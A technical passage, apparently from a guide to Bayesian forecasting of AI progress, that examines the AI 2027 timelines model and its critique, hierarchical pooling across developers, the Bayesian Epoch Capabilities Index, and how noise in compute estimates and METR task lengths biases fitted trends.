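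| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | 131 years |
| 30 | 43.1 | 134,000 years |
| No limit | 45.0 | infinite |

More generally, if each doubling shortens by a fraction a, the horizon becomes infinite after d / a months. A forecaster who is unsure of both numbers might write:

```
d ~ LogNormal(log(4.7), 0.5)   # months for the first doubling
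a ~ Uniform(0, 0.2)            # fraction by which each doubling shortens
T = d / a                      # months until the horizon is infinite
```

In about 15% of simulations the horizon becomes infinite within two years, even though neither prior looks extreme. If the forecaster thinks that probability is too high, it helps to ask about *T* directly, since people can judge a date more easily than a rate of shortening. Someone who expects an infinite horizon in ten years, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, would set *a* to 4.5 / 120, or just under 4%.

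A judgement about the near future alone wouldn't be enough to determine the prior. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, growth is nearly eightfold in a year. A constant doubling time of 4.1 months gives about the same growth over that year, but after three years the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost 90. Bockting and Bürkner found that many different priors typically match the same expert judgements. They suggest repeating the search from different starting points and showing the expert the resulting range of priors.

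### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the *AI 2027* scenario, used the 10% rule in estimating when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes to a threshold that each forecaster chose by judgement. Lifland's median threshold was 10 years of work, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. Lifland gave the 10% rule a 45% probability and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time. The model also added a speed-up to every curve for AI's growing help with research.

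In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model, complaining in part that the result hardly depended on how capable AI currently was. Another reader had rerun the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The starting horizon matters so little because, under the 10% rule, reaching a ten-year horizon takes 37 months from 15 minutes and 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. With a constant doubling time, the lower start would add 13 years. The threshold matters little for the same reason. Lifland's was 80 times Jurkovic's, but under the 10% rule the horizon reaches it only eight months later.

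The test is artificial, since nobody thinks that AI had a 15-nanosecond horizon in 2025, but it shows that in nearly half the simulations the date depended mainly on *d* and *a*. The forecast treated *a* as a fixed value.

titotal also ran the curves backwards to see what they implied about the past. The 10% rule does well here on its own. Over the six years before March 2025 it implies about nine doublings, while METR's 80% horizons went through nearly ten. titotal's own fit of this curve to METR's data gave a first doubling of 4.6 months and a shortening of 8.4%, close to the values in the forecast.

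The mismatch appears once the research speed-up is included. By titotal's calculation, the speed-up equation implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. With Jurkovic's median inputs, the combined curve doubles only about seven times in the six years.

A coding error that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 accounts for much of this. They meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up due to AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. When the model is run backwards in time, the intended formula approaches the speed of unaided human research, while the faulty one approaches zero. The faulty formula also exaggerates the speed-up when the model is run forwards. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, it gives 3.06 instead of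 1.87. The error changed the median date by about nine months, and plotting the simulated past before publication would have revealed it.

Their other method, which Lifland preferred, had a similar inconsistency. It began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland's median inputs put that date about 1.8 years away, with AI's time horizon at 2.7 hours by then. To reach that, the time horizon would need to double only every six months, but the forecasters put the current doubling time at 4.5 months and the later one at about three. Each estimate is defensible, but together they imply a slowdown followed by a sudden acceleration, which nobody had argued for.

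### What the authors changed and what they defended

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after criticism from a reader, Peter Johnson. The revision made the parameter *a* uncertain. It also lowered to 25% the chance that doubling times shorten from the start, and let that chance rise as the time horizon grows. On its own, better modelling of diminishing returns to research delayed the simpler method's median by 13 months. All the changes together moved that median from August 2027 to February 2029.

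Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal, acknowledging several errors, including the RE-Bench inconsistency, and paid a $500 bounty. They withdrew their argument that shrinking delays between training and release supported faster-than-exponential growth, because titotal had shown that this trend was evidence against such growth. They still maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and defended using judgement because nobody has data on many of the factors that matter.

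An infinite horizon isn't necessarily an absurd prediction, either. Eli Lifland argued in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that an AI system better than the best human at every task would succeed at nearly all tasks, however long, and so would have no finite horizon. Growth would then have to become faster than exponential at some point, and Lifland gives this a 90% probability in the later AI Futures Model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that software tasks with easily checked results have already reached this stage, because AI systems can keep noticing and correcting their mistakes.

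This supports an eventual infinity but is little evidence for when it would happen. titotal pointed out that, under the median inputs, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. He asked what could cause such a jump when computing power and staff would hardly change in that time. The model already counted AI's help with research separately. Johnson worried that if that help explained the recent acceleration in METR's data, the acceleration couldn't also support the 10% rule.

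Later data have not settled the matter. By November 2026 the leading systems had a 50% horizon of about a work week. If their 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, the ratio METR found in 2025, it is around 8 hours. The 10% rule without research speed-ups would give 12 hours by then, and constant doubling every 4.5 months would give 5 hours.

titotal was right to expect the model to reproduce known history, but asking for data behind every parameter would rule out almost any forecast of a new technology. A forecaster can reasonably include a belief that no data yet support, provided that the whole model doesn't contradict what has already happened. Passing that test is only a minimum. titotal found another curve that fitted METR's record about as well and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the fitted 10%-style curve was already infinite. Lifland's revised prior is also hard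 to test against the past, because in most simulations the shortening begins, if at all, only at longer horizons than any system had reached at the time.

### Revising a prior and tuning it

A good reason to change a prior is that it implies something known to be false, such as that human researchers made almost no progress before AI helped them. This reason is equally good whether the correction moves the forecast date earlier or later.

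A graph that accompanied *AI 2027* shows the alternative. Each doubling on its curve took 15% less time than the one before, and the scenario's team later explained that they chose this figure so that the superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the right time for the scenario. They meant the graph as an illustration and agreed that they should have labelled it more clearly. Kokotajlo had nonetheless cited a new system's position near the curve as consistent with the scenario's prediction. Because the curve was drawn to reach a chosen date, it is weak evidence for that date, even if the next data point falls on it.

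Forecasters can also tune a model unintentionally if they look for faults only when the answer seems wrong. Lifland admitted to probably having adjusted some parameters towards existing beliefs. For the later model, Lifland tried to prevent this by judging how much harder some time horizons are to reach than others without knowing what value of *a* those judgements implied. It also helps to choose the checks before seeing the forecast date and to publish the date before and after each change, as Lifland did in May 2025.

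How closely a prior should match historical data depends on whether the model will later be fitted to that data. A forecaster who plans to condition on METR's measurements should check the prior only against loose limits, because tailoring it to those measurements would use them twice. A forward simulation is not corrected by a later fit, so its author should compare its output with the whole historical record.

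## Pooling evidence across AI systems and benchmarks with hierarchical models

Forecasters often have to estimate several related quantities, such as the growth rates of different AI developers, with plenty of data on some and very little on others. Setting a separate prior for each one by judgement is laborious, and assuming they are all equal ignores real differences. A hierarchical model treats the quantities as draws from a common distribution, which serves as the prior for each one. It estimates that distribution from the data along with everything else.

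### Partial pooling

Let θⱼ be developer j's true growth rate, in doublings of the time horizon per year, and let yⱼ be the measured rate, with standard error sⱼ:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

yⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, sⱼ)

Here μ is the average rate across developers and τ is the standard deviation of their true rates. If μ and τ are known, the estimate for each developer is an average weighted by precision, as in the earlier example with a single growth rate:

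posterior mean of θⱼ = (yⱼ / sⱼ² + μ / τ²) / (1 / sⱼ² + 1 / τ²)

In a constructed example, μ is 2.8 and τ is 0.5. Two developers both have a measured rate of 4.0, but one has many releases and the other only a few.

| | Long series | Short series |
|---|---|---|
| Measured doublings per year | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard error | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Weight on the developer's own data | 74% | 20% |
| Pooled estimate | 3.7 | 3.0 |
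| Growth in a year at the pooled rate | 13-fold | 8-fold |

The measured rate alone would imply 16-fold growth for both developers. The formula moves the second developer much closer to the average because its high rate could easily be due to measurement error. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Every developer would get the same estimate if τ were zero, and each would keep its own measured rate if τ were very large.

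The data also provide information about τ. Measured rates vary because developers' true rates differ and because of measurement error, so their variance is roughly τ² + s². If ten developers' measured rates had a standard deviation of 0.6, and each had a standard error of 0.3, then τ would be about √(0.6² − 0.3²) = 0.52. A Bayesian model gives μ and τ priors, called hyperpriors, and averages over plausible values of both. With only four developers, the measured spread would be uncertain by about 40%, so the hyperprior for τ would influence the results a good deal.

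The same idea works when the program estimates the trends directly from individual systems:

```
mu   ~ Normal(2, 1)          # typical slope, doublings per year
tau  ~ HalfNormal(0.5)       # how much slopes differ
s    ~ HalfNormal(1)         # scatter around each trend
for each developer j:
    a[j] ~ Normal(0, 5)      # level at year 0
    b[j] ~ Normal(mu, tau)   # slope
for each system i, made by developer j:
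    log2_horizon[i] ~ Normal(a[j] + b[j] * year[i], s)
```

For a new developer with no releases, the program draws a slope from Normal(mu, tau), so the forecast includes both the differences between developers and the uncertainty about their average slope. The same model can be applied to benchmarks instead of developers, with each benchmark's scores (on a suitable scale) rising at a rate drawn from a shared distribution.

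Pooling assumes that the forecaster has no prior reason to expect one developer to grow faster than another. If the forecaster knows that one developer is short of chips, the model will still pull that developer's slope up towards the others unless the expected slope depends on computing power. Pooling will also make an exceptional developer look fairly ordinary until it has released enough systems.

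### Comparing systems that took different tests

The program above needs every system's capability on one scale. METR provides such a scale by testing all systems on tasks from the same suite, but most benchmark data has more gaps. Newer systems often aren't tested on old benchmarks, and older systems were never tested on the new ones.

Item response models, which come from educational testing, deal with this problem. They estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together:

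probability of success = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

As before, σ is the logistic function, so a test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. Discrimination sets how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as ability and the logarithm of the human completion time as difficulty. METR bases difficulty on human times, which are noisy, whereas an item response model estimates it from the pattern of successes and failures.

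Suppose two benchmarks, Q and R, both have a discrimination of 1. System A takes only Q and scores 50%, while system C takes only R and scores 50%. System B takes both, scoring 73% on Q and 27% on R. A score of 73% puts B one unit above Q's difficulty, and 27% puts it one unit below R's. R is therefore two units harder than Q, and C is two units more capable than A. The model predicts that C would score 88% on Q.

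This comparison depends entirely on B. If B's developer had tuned it for benchmark Q and raised its score there to 88%, C would appear to be three units above A instead of two. Real data need many such overlaps, particularly because each benchmark's discrimination is also unknown.

### The original Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

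score of system m on benchmark b = σ(αb × (Cm − Db))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which serves as its discrimination. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible system-benchmark pairs. They excluded systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap.

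The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then fitted the model by least squares, with a penalty on large parameter values. This penalty has the same effect on the best fit as a normal prior with a width chosen in advance.

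On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the most capable systems improved by about 0.55 units a year. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The model used neither time horizons nor release dates, so this agreement is evidence that the scale measures something real.

The fit was weakest for the hardest benchmarks. When every system scores close to zero on a benchmark, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues thought the model probably overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. These estimates depend heavily on the slope. On the index's current scale, a score of 5% puts a system 14 points below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.21, but 37 points below if the slope is 0.08.

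The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale, but they have the two slopes just mentioned, so a system must gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

### The Bayesian version

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI replaced this fit with a Bayesian one, which Álvarez and Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The equation for the expected score is the same. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the rest of the model, which Epoch AI wrote in PyMC and fits with NUTS, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

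Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the likelihood is a beta distribution. Write p for the expected score and s_b for the noise of benchmark b:

score ~ Beta(p × κ, (1 − p) × κ), where κ = (1 − 4s_b²) / (4s_b²)

This choice of κ gives the score a standard deviation of 2s_b√(p(1 − p)), which equals s_b when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. With s_b = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, but only 2 points at 99%.

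The priors are set on a raw scale, before the conversion to index points:

| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Capability, difficulty | Uniform(−50, 50) |
| Slope of each benchmark | LogNormal(0, τ_α) |
| Noise of each benchmark, s_b | LogNormal(ln s_median, τ_s), cut off at 0.5 |
| Spread of slopes, τ_α | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) |
| Typical noise, s_median | LogNormal(ln 0.1, 0.5) |
| Spread of noise, τ_s | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) |

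Constraining the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1 fixes the raw scale without relying on a single benchmark, as the original fit did with WinoGrande.

The model partially pools slopes and noise. A handful of low scores on a new benchmark provides little information about its slope, so the estimate stays close to the slopes of other benchmarks. The model does not pool capabilities, so when a system has few results, its estimate doesn't draw on results from the developer's other systems. This widens some intervals, but it avoids building in any trend that a forecaster might later want to find in the index. Epoch AI includes only systems with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

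Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the change shifted scores by only about one point on average for systems stronger than GPT-4, and had no notable effect at the frontier.

The meaning of the intervals changed from version to version. Ho and colleagues' error bars showed how far a value could move before the fitting error rose by 5%, so they had no probability attached. Later versions of the index had 90% confidence intervals, some of them very lopsided. Qwen3-Max, for instance, scored 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The Bayesian version reports each system's posterior mean and a 90% credible interval, which contains 90% of the posterior probability.

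### The probability that one system is better

The posterior also gives the probability that one system is more capable than another. Each draw contains a capability for every system, so this probability is the share of draws in which the first system's value is higher. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 joint first. After the change, Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

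Separate intervals can't provide these figures, because errors in different systems' scores are correlated. Suppose two systems have posterior means of 169 and 167, each with a standard deviation of 2. The probability that the first is better is 76% if their errors are independent and 94% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, although each system's interval is the same in both cases.

The rescaling is one source of such correlation. A top system with a score of 170 is twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. If a posterior draw shrinks the raw gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% but leaves the raw gap between Sonnet and the top system unchanged, the top system's score rises to 172.1. Other leading systems' scores rise by similar amounts, so their order stays the same. To estimate a trend, a forecaster can account for these shared errors by fitting a line to each posterior draw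 and looking at the spread of the slopes.

A system with a 99% probability of being more capable on this scale can still be worse at some tasks. In mid-September, according to Epoch AI's page on *Alexander Barry*, Astra led the general index but scored 164 on a version limited to software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation in their residuals, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several Claude systems doing worse on a multimodal one. The Bayesian model treats these errors as independent noise, so it will understate the uncertainty in the ranking of two systems if most of the benchmarks they share happen to favour one developer's strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each system four capabilities instead of one.

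### Scores of 100%

A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the best fit to a perfect score would be infinite capability. The beta distribution also can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1. Epoch AI therefore clips scores above 0.999 to 0.999 and scores below 0.001 to 0.001. Within two weeks of the change, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the treatment of perfect scores affects the results.

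A constructed calculation shows why. Take a single perfect score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and noise of 0.1, and find the capability that makes the clipped score most likely:

| Perfect score clipped to | Best-fitting expected score | Capability if slope is 0.21 | Capability if slope is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97.4% | 163 | 191 |
| 0.999 | 98.8% | 167 | 201 |
| 0.9999 | 99.3% | 169 | 207 |

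The system answered every question correctly in all three cases. A hundred questions are too few to distinguish a true success rate of 99.9% from one of 99.99%. But the choice between these limits moves the estimate by 2 points on the steep benchmark and 6 on the shallow one, because tiny differences in score near the top of the curve correspond to large differences in capability.

The beta likelihood contributes to the problem. In this example, moving the limit from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the likelihood of an expected score of 99%, relative to one of 95%, about ninefold. With a limit of 1, the likelihood would be infinite for every expected score above about 96% and zero for every one below.

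In the full index, a system's other scores limit its estimate, and the rule requiring four scores between 10% and 90% ensures that every qualifying system has such scores. But Epoch AI also keeps a qualifying system's near-perfect scores, and the strongest systems have the most of them. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks. Clipping therefore matters most for the systems that determine the trend at the frontier.

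One remedy is to model the number of correct answers instead of the percentage. A binomial likelihood gives 100 correct answers out of 100 a probability of p¹⁰⁰, which needs no clipping and changes little between p = 0.999 and p = 0.9999. A beta-binomial likelihood would also allow for the extra noise in benchmark scores. Epoch AI would need to know how many questions each benchmark has, and benchmarks that award partial credit don't fit a model of counts directly. A simpler check is to refit the index with several clipping limits and publish the range of results.

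Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real benchmarks also contain faulty questions, which can keep even a perfect system below 100%. The logistic curve then counts the lost points as a lack of capability. METR's curve had a similar problem with unexpected failures on very short tasks.

### What a straight line on the index means

Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index rose in a straight line, at 14 points a year, after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These systems work through a problem at length before answering. Systems without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. The straight line does not necessarily mean that capability itself is now growing at a constant rate.

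The main objection is that the units come from the model. The logistic curve makes a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark count for as much capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Nobody has measured whether these are equal improvements in any other sense, and the data can't settle the matter. Let A = eᶜ and B = eᴰ, where C and D are capability and difficulty. Then:

σ(α × (C − D)) = Aᵅ / (Aᵅ + Bᵅ)

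Both sides predict the same score for every system on every benchmark, so A is as good a measure of capability as C. But a straight line in C is an exponential curve in A. At 14 points a year, a system's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) multiply by 19 each year on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and by 3 on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in index points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, so linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

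Changes in the benchmarks could also affect the estimated trend. People design new benchmarks to be hard for current systems, so recent systems face different tests from older ones. The model can separate stronger systems from harder tests only because it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, with only the position and steepness varying. If newer benchmarks depart from that curve in a consistent way, they can make the estimated trend more or less curved than the real one.

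This objection weakens some findings more than others. Changing the units never changes the order of the systems. A smooth change of units can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a sudden change in the growth rate. The jump from 6 to 14 points a year is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than the straight line since then is of steady progress. However, a sudden change in the kind of benchmarks used could also produce such a jump.

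The size of a departure from the trend is harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, about six points above the 168 expected from Claude Fable 5's score in June and a trend of 14 points a year. The difference could be a real acceleration, but changing the clipping limit for one perfect score on a shallow benchmark has about as large an effect.

The choice of units is an important assumption in extrapolation, because a straight line in C and a straight line in A give very different forecasts. A forecaster can at least make the assumption testable by converting the extrapolated index back into benchmark scores. For a system at 150, another 14 points would raise the expected score from 72% to 98% on ARC-AGI and from 59% to 82% on WeirdML.

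## Allowing for noisy data on compute and benchmark tasks

Forecasters often predict AI capability from something easier to project, such as the amount of computation used to train a system. AI developers seldom publish that amount, so many of the figures in public databases are outsiders' estimates. METR's task lengths are also uncertain, because they come from timing a handful of people or, for tasks with no successful timed attempt, from a researcher's judgement. An ordinary regression treats such numbers as exact, whereas a measurement-error model treats each true value as another unknown with its own distribution, and the recorded value as a noisy reading of it.

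### How noise flattens a slope

A program that relates capability to training compute might look like this:

```
for each system i:
    x[i]     ~ Normal(m, w)              # true log10 of training compute
    x_rec[i] ~ Normal(x[i], e)           # recorded estimate
    y[i]     ~ Normal(a + b * x[i], s)   # measured capability
```

The forecaster observes `x_rec` and `y`, and the engine estimates the true values `x` along with the regression line. Replacing `x` with `x_rec` in the last line of code would turn the program back into an ordinary regression.

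Random errors in capability push some points above the line and others below it. The fitted slope is still right on average, although its interval is wider. Errors in compute do more damage. They spread the points out sideways with no matching change in capability, which makes the fitted line too shallow. The least-squares slope is the covariance of recorded compute and capability, divided by the variance of recorded compute. Independent errors leave the covariance unchanged on average but add to the variance, so:

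fitted slope = b × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

Suppose true log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 1.0 across systems, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, or about a factor of three. The slope is then multiplied by 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If capability really rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the regression will estimate about 8. Adding more systems narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

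Whether to correct the slope depends on the question. The shallow, uncorrected slope gives the best prediction for a new system whose compute estimate is as noisy as the others. But a forecaster needs the steeper, corrected slope to predict what will happen when a developer actually uses ten times as much compute.

The forecaster has to get the size of the error from outside the regression, using repeated measurements or at least an informed prior for `e`. If everything is normally distributed, a steep line with noisy compute figures produces the same pattern of points as a shallow line with exact ones.

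### Estimates of training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the organisation fills in figures that developers don't publish. Its researchers prefer to count operations. For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × units of training text × passes through the text. If they lack those details, they multiply the chip-time by the chips' peak speed and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the training run achieved. For example, OpenAI trained iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, for about 2,500 chip-days, which comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations at an assumed utilisation of 30%. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50%, so the utilisation assumption adds little error, but other assumptions can add much more.

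When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. It warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark results. They come from a fitted curve of scores against compute, so including them would make the relationship look tighter than it is.

Epoch AI also grades its records and gives a 90% interval for each grade. The last column below shows what the formula implies if every record in a dataset had the same grade and true log₁₀ compute had a standard deviation of 1.0:

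| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation of log₁₀ error | Slope shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 0.91 | 0.55 |

A measurement-error model can give each record its own `e`, so the forecaster can keep the speculative records but give them less weight.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. The slope on logarithmic scales was 0.694, so horizons grew about fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute. If noise had flattened the slope to 0.8 of its true value, the true slope would be about 0.87, and horizons would have grown about 7.4-fold. Neither figure isolates the effect of compute, since algorithms improved over the same period.

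This correction may also be too large, because the formula assumes that estimates scatter around the true values. Someone with little information might instead record a cautious best guess, close to what similar systems used, so that the true values scatter around the guesses. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and it doesn't flatten the slope of a straight line. Compute databases probably contain both kinds of error, so it is worth fitting the model with and without the correction.

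### Errors that many estimates share

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic had earlier contacted the writer Ethan Mollick to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025.

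Errors in the same direction are unsurprising, because estimators reuse their assumptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes outside estimates, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series started with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov responded to Kaplan's figures by revising the assumed number format, utilisation and amount of training text per parameter. The new assumptions implied half as much hardware, equivalent to about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips instead of 50,000. Anyone who had made the same assumptions about several systems would have to revise all of those estimates together.

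The program above can't correct a shared error, because it assumes that errors are independent and mostly cancel out. With 25 systems and independent errors of 0.5, the average error has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If all 25 estimates also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, that figure rises to 0.32, and no number of extra systems will bring it below 0.3. One remedy is to add an unknown offset for each developer:

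```
x_rec[i] ~ Normal(x[i] + offset[developer[i]], e)
```

Capability scores provide little information about the offset, since a developer with overestimated compute looks much like one with inefficient algorithms. Disclosures are more useful. If a developer states that a particular system used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the forecaster can condition on `x[i] < 26`. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so to use it this way the forecaster has to guess which ones.

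A shared error that makes every estimate three times too high moves the line sideways without changing its slope. But if the estimates are right for older systems and three times too high for newer ones, a true 100-fold increase looks like a 300-fold increase, and the slope falls to 0.81 of its true value. A general upward bias would also inflate forecasts of how many systems will cross a fixed threshold, such as Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by early 2027.

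### How noisy METR's task lengths are

In METR's success curve, task length is the predictor, so noise in the lengths flattens the curve. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, measured this noise for METR's March 2026 research note. He compared different people's times on the same task, and compared METR's prior estimates with successful timings for tasks that had both. About 80% of single timings fell within a factor of roughly three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

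On a natural-logarithm scale, the standard deviation is 0.78 for a single timing and 1.05 for an estimate. When METR has several timings, it takes their geometric mean, which reduces the noise. With three successful timings, the standard deviation is 0.78 / √3 = 0.45, and 80% of the means should fall within a factor of 1.8. Estimates may be noisier than Barry's figure implies. In an online discussion, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of the estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three, which would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3.

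A flatter curve makes the 80% horizon too short, because tasks have to be much shorter than the 50% horizon before the success rate reaches 80%. Flattening tilts the curve around the middle of the task suite, so it hardly changes the 50% horizon of a system whose 50% point is near the middle. For a strong system, whose 50% point is near the longest tasks, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The longest recorded task lengths also tend to be overestimates, since a task is more likely to appear among the longest if the error in its recorded length was upward.

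As a simple check, Barry lowered every task length above 8 hours to 8 hours. This reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by 10–15%, but some remained above 8 hours, which suggests that the long horizons weren't due to a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths.

### Correcting for noise with SIMEX

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. Barry applied it as follows:

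1. Add random noise to the task lengths, with a variance λ times that of the noise already there, and make 200 such datasets for each value of λ.
2. Refit the time horizon on every dataset.
3. Fit the curve (horizon with added noise) / (observed horizon) = e^(kλ) to the results.
4. Extrapolate to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by e^(−k).

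The correction has a large effect on Claude Opus 4.6. With METR's usual logistic curve, its 50% horizon falls from about 12 hours to under 8, while its 80% horizon rises slightly. Together these changes mean that the steepness β rises from about 0.59 to 0.77. Barry repeated the correction with other curves, including one that gives all AI systems the same steepness:

| Success curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
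|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate steepness for each system | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic, shared steepness | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

The correction reduced the gap between the two logistic curves at the 50% point from more than three and a half hours to 13 minutes, so noise in the task lengths may have caused much of the disagreement.

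The extrapolation is the weak step, because nobody can observe what happens when noise is removed. The result depends on the choice of curve. In the linear example, doubling the error variance reduces the fitted slope from 0.80 to 0.67 of its true value, and an exponential curve through those two points gives 0.96 at zero noise instead of the correct 1. METR's data also add a good deal of chance variation. When Barry doubled the noise, the 95% range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from no change to an increase of 150%. He couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%, and he still considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty.

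A 36% reduction is about 0.64 doublings, or 12 weeks of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. That matters little for a forecast several years ahead, unless it also changes the trend. It might, because SIMEX made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5, and correcting only the newest systems would lower the end of the trend line and lengthen the estimated doubling time. Release dates are exact, so the trend isn't flattened the way regressions on compute are.

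### Putting the noise inside the model

A Bayesian model can include the noise directly, with no need to extrapolate. METR's public data contain the individual human timings, so each task's true length can be an unknown that the timings inform:

```
for each task j:
    log_t[j] ~ Normal(m, w)                     # true log length
    for each successful timing k of task j:
        log_time[j,k] ~ StudentT(nu, log_t[j], s_time)
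    if task j has only an estimate:
        log_est[j] ~ Normal(log_t[j], s_est)
for each attempt by system i at task j:
    success ~ Bernoulli(σ(β[i] * (log_h[i] - log_t[j])))
```

The Student-t distribution resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, which suits these timings because some people take far longer than others on the same task. Leave-one-out scores estimate how well a model predicts each observation when fitted without that observation, and higher is better. The Student-t model scores −1,097, a lognormal model −1,165 and a Weibull model −1,219. The Weibull does badly because its logarithm always has its longer tail on the left, while the logarithms of the real timings have theirs on the right.

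The choice of noise distribution affects how much one slow person counts. If three people take 1, 1 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, but a Student-t model with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.5 puts the most likely length at about 1.2 hours. For tasks whose length is only estimated, the assumed noise seems to matter less. Raising its standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.25 changes the fit only slightly.

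When the model includes noise in the recorded task lengths, repeated failures by strong AI systems at a task recorded as ten minutes will push the estimate of how long it takes people above ten minutes. But the task may really take people ten minutes and be unusually hard for AI, a possibility the program above can't represent.

### What an 80% time horizon means

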